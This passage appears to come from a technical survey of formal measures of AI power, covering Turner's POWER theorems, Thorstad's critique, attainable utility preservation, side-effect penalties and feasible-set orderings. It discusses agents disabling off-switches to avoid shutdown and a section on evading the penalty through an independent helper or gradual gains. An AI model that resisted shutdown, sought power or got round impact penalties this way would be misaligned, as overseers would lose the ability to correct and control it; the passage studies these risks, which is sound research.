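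To compute POWER for the three machines, we give each outcome an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent sees the rewards, gives the best command and then stays where the machine puts it, so POWER is the average reward of the best command, whatever the discount factor. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 2/3 on the two-sure machine and 4/5 on the four-sure machine.

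On the four-noisy machine, the agent gives the command for the best outcome and gets that outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. That amounts to 0.6 times the best reward plus 0.1 times the sum of all four:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68

An agent that had to commit before seeing the rewards would average 1/2 on every machine. Subtracting 1/2 from POWER gives the option value in the same sense as in the land example.

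| Machine | POWER | Value of committing blindly | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sure | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Four-sure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Four-noisy | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The four-noisy machine now ranks slightly above the two-sure machine, although it has less empowerment. Once a machine has settled on an outcome, the agent has no choices left. Its option value is then 0, but its POWER is 1/2.

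Turner and colleagues give an example in which POWER depends on the discount factor γ. An agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, which it must leave on the next step. If the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from about 0.67 when only the next step's reward counts to about 0.58 when rewards at all steps count almost equally. If the agent could also stay in the neighbouring state, its POWER would be 2/3 for any discount factor.

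### How the choice of reward functions changes the result

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function in the distribution rewards shutdown, a state of permanent shutdown has the maximum POWER. The ranking of the two-sure and four-noisy machines can change even between distributions that treat all four outcomes alike.

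| Rewards | Two-sure | Four-sure | Four-noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome independently random between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| One outcome, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| One outcome, chosen at random, is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The two-sure machine can hit a single target only half the time, because the target is often C or D. It can always avoid a single disaster, because at least one of its two reliable options is safe, while the noisy machine has a 10 percent chance of producing the disaster. To rank the two machines, an evaluator has to decide what sorts of goals matter.

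Giving every state an independent reward, as is usual, also brings back the objection to counting. Suppose that the two-sure machine could produce B with a red or a blue casing, and that someone listed these as separate states. With independent rewards, POWER would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, as if the paint mattered as much as the difference between A and B. If both versions of B always had the same reward, POWER would stay at 2/3. Reward functions that reflect what people or AI systems might plausibly want would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to choose them.

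### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by proving results that hold for most reward functions, whatever distribution one starts from. They define "most" in an unusual way, by keeping the reward values fixed and reassigning them to the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if at least as many of these rearrangements support it as contradict it.

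Suppose an agent at a fork can go left and be shut down permanently, or go right and then choose between two other permanent outcomes. Suppose also that the three final outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, ignoring what the agent earns on the way. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so going right is best in the other four, or two thirds of them. If the right-hand path led to 99 permanent outcomes instead of two, going right would be best in 99 percent of the possible arrangements.

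The general theorem compares two states, P and Q. Suppose that, after relabelling some states, the agent can do everything useful from P that it can do from Q. Then P has at least as much POWER as Q for most reward functions, at every discount factor. A way of moving around counts as useful only if it is the single best one for some reward function, which excludes alternating for ever between two rooms when the agent could settle in the better of them. The proof pairs up rearrangements of the rewards. Whenever Q has more POWER under one arrangement, swapping the matching labels produces another in which P has more, so Q can never have more POWER in a majority of arrangements.

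A similar theorem covers actions. If the futures after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures after another, the action with more futures tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. The conditions are strict. The optimality claim, for example, requires that the agent have no other way to reach the states that the two actions lead to. In the paper's example, a robot is in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

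Randomness can prevent the match even when the conclusion is obvious. The four-sure machine has at least as much POWER as the four-noisy machine for any reward function, because the best outcome is never worse than a mixture of outcomes. But relabelling A, B, C and D cannot turn a 70 percent chance of an outcome into a certainty, so the theorem does not apply to these two machines. Turner and colleagues also mention irregular randomness as an obstacle for their broader results.

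Those broader results concern agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend to end up where more permanent or endlessly repeating outcomes are available, but the theorem doesn't determine what they do on the way. A robot may well pass through the middle of a room, though it is unlikely to settle there. An agent can't pass through shutdown in the same way, because it can never leave. In a Pac-Man position that Turner and colleagues discuss, going left kills the player, while the other directions leave open thousands of long-run outcomes. It is therefore better not to go left for most reward functions, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

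POWER also differs little between two states if the agent can get from either one to the other in one step with certainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose only one step. A sudden large change in POWER must therefore come from a move that the agent cannot undo in one step or from a change in the world, although small changes can still add up over many moves.

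### More POWER does not always make an action more likely

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, so the theorems are not circular. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east. Going north gives access to every long-run outcome available after going north-east, plus one more. With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor of 1, POWER is 3/4 to the north, the average of the best of three random rewards, and 2/3 to the north-east, the average of the best of two.

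Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the agent can also reach the best outcome by going north-east, and going north is a detour. The state with higher POWER can be the less likely choice because POWER depends on how much the agent can get on average, while an action's likelihood depends on how often it is optimal. An observer who always predicted a move to the state with higher POWER would be wrong two times out of three here, even about a perfectly rational agent with random goals.

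### Agents that are not optimal

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function.

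One example is an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. Half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, half of all actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to a third outcome, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find three of the five outcomes but will almost certainly never find the other two.

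With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about this world has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. Its POWER rises to 3/4 when it has found the three easy outcomes and to 5/6 when it knows all five, so it gains power by learning, without changing its position. Its knowledge also determines which state gives it more power. While it knows only the easy outcomes, the left-hand state offers it two outcomes and the right-hand state only one. When it knows everything, the right-hand state offers three. An evaluator who assumed optimal play would therefore overrate the right-hand state for a less capable agent, and one who assumed limited knowledge would underrate it for a more capable agent.

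Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to any decision procedure that is "parametrically retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Suppose an agent at the fork picks the best of the three final outcomes nine times in ten, and one at random otherwise. It is not optimal, but moving the highest reward to another outcome still redirects it, so in four of the six arrangements it will usually avoid shutdown. Turner thinks many useful methods of training AI systems are retargetable in this way. He also proves that when more power is at stake, a larger proportion of the settings lead the procedure to seek it.

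The argument is less direct for trained systems, because it must assume that changing the reward in training changes what the system ends up pursuing. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, quotes Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli as calling this step speculation. They compare changing the reward to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. Thorstad replies that this conjecture needs its own detailed argument and, even if correct, covers only systems trained by reinforcement learning.

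### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that AI systems will disempower humanity. Most of his objections concern the prediction of behaviour, but one also counts against POWER as a measure. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

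Thorstad thinks neither response helps the theorems. If real agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to how attractive it is, and the fact that shutdown is a single state does not show that agents will avoid it.

Suppose Dreamland has 99 states and the agent can stay in any of them. If the states have independent uniform rewards, an agent inside has a POWER of 0.99, more than at any of the three machines. If all 99 states always have the same reward, its POWER is 1/2, the same as that of an agent that has been shut down. Dreamland is therefore a good objection to giving every state an independent reward, for the same reason as the painted casings. It does not refute the idea of averaging attainable utility over goals, provided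 that similar states get similar rewards.

The general proof no longer applies if the rewards are corrected in this way. The theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards, including those that give wildly different rewards to 99 ways of counting sheep. If one excludes these as unrealistic, one has to examine each situation separately. The conclusion may still hold, because the alternatives to shutdown in a real deployment usually differ in ways that affect how well many goals are met, such as which project gets finished or who receives the money. However, the theorems don't establish this claim about deployments.

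Thorstad also doubts that POWER is the kind of power people worry about. He cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI systems might disempower people. They could hold illegitimate power over us, take away our ability to build flourishing lives, or remove our influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An agent could have a lot of POWER without doing any of these things, because the formula does not mention other people. Thorstad adds that an agent could even seek POWER by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. That is true when the calculation uses only the agent's own goal, but when it uses a broad range of goals, shutdown leaves the agent with no option value.

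Thorstad's main objection to the prediction of behaviour is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show what the agent will do with its original ones. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most rearrangements would favour a crime. But this doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values come from his upbringing and moral sense rather than being assigned at random.

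The objection does not affect POWER as a measure, which uses the reward functions only for measurement. It is a strong objection to the prediction, however, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They write that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

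Thorstad thinks these theorems generally leave out too much about the people who build AI systems. His clearest example is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They imagine a universe divided into regions of bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives some regions more weight than others. The agent therefore scrambles bits in low-weight regions to get energy for making more 1s in high-weight regions, which is bad for any people living in the low-weight regions. Thorstad replies that the designers could give the people's region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

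There is some weak evidence that designers would succeed in something like this. Thorstad, who is fairly optimistic about language models, told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, saying that its purpose would be to save lives. The evidence is weak because it concerns what one model said about an imaginary situation. Turner's dissertation answers this kind of argument by separating knowledge from motivation, since a system may know what its designers wanted and still act on a different objective. It also describes a scenario in which agents rewarded only for completing tasks learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AI systems, because these improved their performance in training. Goals that arose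 this way would favour power, though they would not be random rearrangements either.

Thorstad makes a related complaint that the agents in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against it, because the models come from reinforcement learning. This objection is weaker against the theorems than he suggests, because they concern which actions would be best for a given reward function, however the agent works that out, and the reward function could reflect moral reasons. But the theorems give no information about how likely such a reward function is.

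Even an agent that wanted to keep its options open might not want to disempower anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that removing people from control could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

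## Changes in attainable utility as a running gauge

POWER, the average of attainable utility over many reward functions, describes an agent's position. An overseer would also want to know which of the agent's actions changed that position. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a training method that calculates a change of this kind for every action and subtracts it from the agent's reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP to limit side effects, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment because nobody thought to forbid it.

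"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" describes reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and then correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment. But if the agent keeps roughly the same ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will probably still be able to pursue the right one, even though nobody has written it down yet.

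### How the penalty works

The designers supply the reward function for the task, R, and a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to R_N. For each auxiliary function, Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of taking action a in state s, meaning the best expected total discounted reward for an agent that takes a now and afterwards does whatever is best for Rᵢ. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then trains on this reward:

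R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Both sums run over the auxiliary functions, so the fraction is the average absolute change divided by the average attainable utility after doing nothing. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the change counts against the task. Turner and colleagues say it loosely expresses how misspecified the designers think the task may be.

The agent can learn the Q-values by Q-learning, a standard method that starts with a guess for every state and action and corrects it after each step. If the agent took action a in state s and arrived in s′, it makes this update for every auxiliary function:

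Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current guess is 0, the step brought no auxiliary reward, and the best guess from the new state is 0.9. With γ = 0.996, the bracket equals 0.896, so a learning rate of 0.5 raises the guess to 0.448. One step of experience can update all the auxiliary functions at once, even though the agent is pursuing none of them. The Q-values and the penalty converge if there are finitely many states and actions and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates hold.

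### Gains and changes on the three machines

Suppose an agent at the two-sure machine gets a single chance to exchange it for another. If the agent does nothing, it keeps the two-sure machine permanently. The auxiliary goals are "reach A", "reach B", "reach C" and "reach D", each worth 1 if the agent succeeds. Without discounting, its attainable utilities are now (1, 1, 0, 0).

| New machine | Attainable utilities | Mean change | Mean absolute change | Mean loss |
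|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sure | (1, 1, 1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four-noisy | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Broken machine | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sure control of C and D only | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mean change equals the change in POWER when one randomly chosen outcome is worth 1 and the others 0. AUP penalises the mean absolute change, which is the same whether the agent's options are doubled, made unreliable or destroyed. The penalty is highest when the agent swaps A and B for C and D, which leaves its POWER unchanged. A high AUP penalty therefore indicates that an action has changed what the agent can do, but the signs of the changes are needed to tell whether the agent has gained power.

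### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds, small maps that each give the agent one way to go wrong. In one, the short route permanently pushes a crate into a corner. In another, the short route runs into a person pacing back and forth. In a third, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase breaks, and must not put it back afterwards. In a fourth, the agent must not block a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, and the best outcome is to accept shutdown with the task unfinished.

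The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. The experimenters recorded a penalty of 2 for the side effect, but the agent never observed this penalty. They used 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1, and trained for 6,000 episodes with λ = 0.67. The full version of AUP used a perfect model of the world to compare what would happen over nine steps. The other versions each changed one feature.

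| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP comparing with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
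| AUP comparing with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The random functions contained no information about crates or people, and just five of them were enough in a separate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

Of the five worlds, the off-switch world comes closest to testing power-seeking. An agent that has shut down can attain nothing, so disabling the switch keeps its attainable utility much higher than doing nothing would. A penalty on the absolute change counts this difference, as would a penalty on gains alone, but a penalty on losses alone does not, because the agent loses nothing by staying on.

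The version without a model failed because it considered only one step of doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent remains on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the off-switch on the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing on that step is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the second. The difference is only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. Simulating several more steps of doing nothing includes the shutdown in the comparison, and the difference becomes 250.

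Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone, at least when changes were measured against never having acted. But they note that this result does not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They add that penalising every change discourages desirable ones. The evidence that AUP makes agents accept shutdown is therefore limited to very small worlds and depends on how the experimenter represents shutdown.

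### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is close to AUP and slightly older. The reachability of a state y from a state x is γ to the power of the number of steps that the quickest route takes, or the expected value of this if the world is random. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is then an average over all states y:

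penalty = average of max(reachability of y from the baseline state − reachability of y from the current state, 0)

The baseline state is the state the world would be in under some reference course of events. If only the four outcomes count, this penalty equals the value in the "mean loss" column for each of the three machines, so an agent could acquire the four-sure machine without penalty. AUP becomes almost the same measure if it counts only losses and has one auxiliary function for each state, which rewards only arrival in that state.

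Averaging over many states makes the penalty grow with the damage. An older approach measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. In a gridworld where the agent has to move a box irreversibly to reach its goal, that approach gave the agent no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner. Relative reachability and AUP both led the agent to push the box to the side, where the agent could still move it.

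A penalty on losses of empowerment would miss some changes in which states an agent can reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could lose access to one state and gain access to another with no change in empowerment. For example, an agent that could reliably reach either state A or state B might now be able to reliably reach only C or D.

The choice of baseline can give an agent a reason to do things nobody wanted. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for everything that has changed since, including changes other people made. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld with a sushi restaurant where a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With a starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty led the agent to take the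 sushi off the belt, even at the best of eight penalty weights. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left it alone. In Turner and colleagues' pallet world, the starting-state version of AUP interfered for the same reason.

Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted removes this incentive, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In the vase world, the vase would have broken without the agent. An agent that has rescued it and collected the reward then receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

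AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. This is called the stepwise baseline. It penalizes each action once and never penalizes doing nothing. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage and closing the door would not reduce the agent's penalty.

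They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. This brings back the incentive to undo the task, so they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, such as at every step that the vase is intact. That puts more of the burden back on whoever writes the reward.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper also replaces the penalty with a bonus. The agent imagines that after its present task it will receive another, unknown one in the same world, and it earns a bonus for how well it could do that:

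bonus = β × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is its attainable utility. The agent receives the full bonus when the task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step. The weight β is the highest at which the agent still completes its task. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the future goal.

This simple form rewards the agent for something very like POWER, and it creates an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues define this incentive as present when, with the task reward removed, some policy would earn more of the bonus than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. In their smallest example, the world moves permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the move keeps both states within reach, so it earns more of the bonus unless the second state is much more likely than the first to be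 the goal of a future task. With γ = 0.99, it would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

To fix this, they imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the bonus depends on the slower of the two, so the real agent gets no credit for being able to do more than the second one. In the example of the three machines, if the two-sure machine is the baseline and the four outcomes are equally likely tasks, the average is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 if the agent acquires the four-sure machine and falls to 0.35 with the four-noisy one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, this version never gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

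In the sushi restaurant, the agent with the simple bonus interfered every time and the agent with the remedy never did. Both avoided the side effects in the worlds with a vase, with a box, and with two boxes and coins to collect. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state still pushed boxes into bad positions. When the experimenters replaced exact values with learned ones, the agents caused some side effects.

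Chance events remain a problem. Suppose a visitor who comes into a room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the visitor when that happens, and should not break the vase itself the rest of the time. To do both, it would have to know whether the visitor would have knocked over the vase without it, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make that possible outside a simulation.

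AUP and the future-task bonus also protect only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. The customer whose sushi disappears has lost an option too, but neither calculation includes it.

### SafeLife and later uses

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so small disturbances can spread. The agent had to create grey cells in marked places or remove red ones. The task reward ignored the green cells, and the experimenters measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

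Random rewards for every state would have been far too hard to learn from here, so a neural network produced a single auxiliary reward function instead. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning the Q-values for it. Then the agent trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula no longer divided by the attainable utility of doing nothing. The baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty.

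| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method that penalizes any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changes on its own. In the fourth task, agents trained with this penalty usually wandered around and earned no reward.

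The results are good for a method that uses one arbitrary goal, though Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in. When they raised λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Their results with four and eight auxiliary functions surprised them, because adding functions in the gridworlds had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. The score measured only damage to green cells, so these tests give no evidence on whether the penalty restrains gains in power.

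Later researchers have borrowed parts of the method, but there seems to be no published test of AUP itself at a much larger scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only harmful changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace attainable utilities with scores from language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) lists reachability and attainable-utility penalties as earlier work, but it directly tests whether language-model agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Turner wrote in his dissertation that he had an approach for reducing an agent's impact but none that reliably prevents power-seeking.

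### Acting through a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain, so an agent can evade the penalty by building something else that acts for it. Suppose the agent at the two-sure machine wants outcome C and can build a helper that operates a four-sure machine. It programs the helper to produce C unless the agent starts pursuing one of the auxiliary goals, in which case the helper gives the agent no assistance. The penalty depends on what the agent could attain if it pursued each auxiliary goal, and in each of those cases the helper would refuse to assist, so the attainable utilities remain (1, 1, 0, 0) and the penalty is zero. Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing for ever, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline.

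The trick works only if the agent gives up control. If the helper took orders, the agent could order it to achieve C, and the agent's attainable utility for C would rise to 1. AUP can therefore detect the power an agent gains from tools it commands, but not from independent systems it has set up to do what it wants.

Simulating further ahead does not close the loophole in general, because the agent can program the helper to behave well along whatever course of events the calculation simulates. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted is harder to evade, since the helper must then avoid anything that changes what the agent could attain. But the helper may still use abilities that would have incurred a penalty for the agent. Another option is to treat the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a helper, which might include a scheduled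 script or a paid contractor.

Another proposed repair is to penalise only increases in the agent's ability to do its own task. Building a helper that advances the task should then incur a penalty, and the agent has no reason to build any other kind. But the agent can program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and not at all if it is finished a turn late. Building and pausing are then worth the same at every step, so the penalty is zero.

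The repaired measure also loses much of its appeal. It no longer protects the ability to pursue other goals, and it requires knowing what the agent wants, which may not be the reward it was trained on.

### Small steps, doing nothing and the scale

An agent can lower its total penalty by gaining power gradually, because the formula divides each change by what the agent could already attain. If we leave out λ, the penalty for going from two attainable outcomes to four is 2/2 = 1 in one move, 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83 in two moves, and about 0.69 in very many tiny moves. The penalty for a tenfold gain is 9 in one move and about 2.3 if the gain is gradual enough.

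Removing the division, as in the SafeLife version, solves that problem. But the penalty is still small when the agent gains power it could also have gained later, because attainable utility already includes that power. Suppose an auxiliary goal has a value of 1 once the agent reaches a control room ten steps away. With γ = 0.996, its attainable utility is already 0.96 before the agent sets out. Each step towards the room adds about 0.004 compared with pausing, so the penalty for the whole journey is only about 0.04. Simulating a period of waiting makes little difference if the room will still be open afterwards. The penalty is large only when the agent takes an opportunity that would otherwise disappear, as in the off-switch world.

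The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Steering along the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and they know of no easy way to define such a default for every task.

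The scale can also produce arbitrary results. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the fraction exactly 1. The agent's reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 it never finished. The fraction also depends on how the designers write the auxiliary rewards. Adding 1 to all of them at every step changes neither the best policies nor the differences between Q-values, but with γ = 0.996 it adds 250 to each value in the denominator. The penalty for exchanging the two-sure machine for the four-sure one would then fall from 1 to about 0.002. Turner and colleagues show that dividing by the penalty for some mild action avoids this, but the designers must then choose that action.

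## Where the measures agree and where they conflict

Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward shrinks an AUP penalty without changing what the agent can do. A comparison that uses no rewards, units or weights would avoid this problem. In one simple version, an agent has at least as much power in position A as in position B if it could achieve from A everything it could achieve from B. This rule settles some comparisons beyond dispute but leaves many open, and the measures conflict mostly over those.

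### The feasible set

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes this rule exact as part of a study of how an AI adviser can gain control over people who follow its advice. Each policy gives the agent a certain share of its discounted time in each state, taking each action. The feasible set F(x) contains every such distribution that some policy could produce from state x. State x is at least as powerful as state x′ when

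F(x) ⊇ F(x′),

which means that F(x) contains all of F(x′). Equivalently, the agent could do at least as well from x as from x′ under every possible reward function. To see why, suppose that F(x) lacked one of the distributions in F(x′). Since the agent can mix its policies at random, F(x) has no gaps or dents, so there would be some reward function for which the missing distribution beat everything in F(x).

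Taken literally, this order never ranks two different states. The agent's time horizon includes the present moment, so a reward function that rewards only being in x′ always gives a higher value to an agent that is already there. Oberman's results don't have this problem, because they compare the same state at different levels of reliance on the adviser. For the three machines, counting only the final outcomes avoids it.

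An agent at the four-sure machine can imitate either of the other machines, so its feasible set contains theirs. At the two-sure machine, C and D never happen, while at the four-noisy machine every outcome has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the agent does. These two feasible sets do not overlap, so the order does not rank them.

Oberman calls this order Layer 1. It is only partial. In his example, it does not rank a wealthy person who cannot leave the house against a poor person who can go anywhere. Layer 2 consists of measures that assign a number to each feasible set and never fall when the set grows. These measures can contradict one another only about pairs that Layer 1 leaves unranked, so anything proved for Layer 1 holds for all of them. They can still differ on whether a larger set scores higher or the same. The four-sure machine has more empowerment than the two-sure machine,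 but if the only goal is to avoid one bad outcome, both have a POWER of 1.

### Choosing between positions with unknown goals

Tarsney begins with nearly the same relation but asks whether it predicts behaviour. He calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery, and compares positions by the lotteries an agent could choose there. He imagines a random agent, which maximises expected utility for goals drawn from some probability distribution. This distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no goals and give no weight to complete indifference. He defines four ways one position can be more powerful than another.

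| Relation | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker position's lotteries, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | The same, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same, with room to improve in every direction | More than half the time |

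The four-sure machine beats the four-noisy one by interiority, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want to swap the noisy machine for the sure one and would accept at least a small risk to do so. The four-sure machine beats the two-sure machine only by inclusion, because an agent whose favourite outcome is A can already get it from the two-sure machine and gains nothing by switching. Permuted inclusion allows outcomes to be relabelled, so sure control of C and D also ranks equal to sure control of A and B. Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on the same relabelling.

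Tarsney argues that inclusion covers several of the aims that Omohundro and Bostrom list. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed. An agent that receives free information could ignore it. In this idealised picture, survival and information therefore never shrink the set of lotteries available to the agent. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and inclusion does not rank such choices.

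Allowing outcomes to be relabelled makes more positions comparable, but the comparisons predict less about which position an agent will choose. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first path's lottery into the first of these two, so the path with a choice has more power by permuted inclusion. Yet an agent with random preferences takes each path half the time, depending only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it only moves more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, which appeals to agents that would have taken that path anyway.

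Tarsney also proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares two powers:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- The agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

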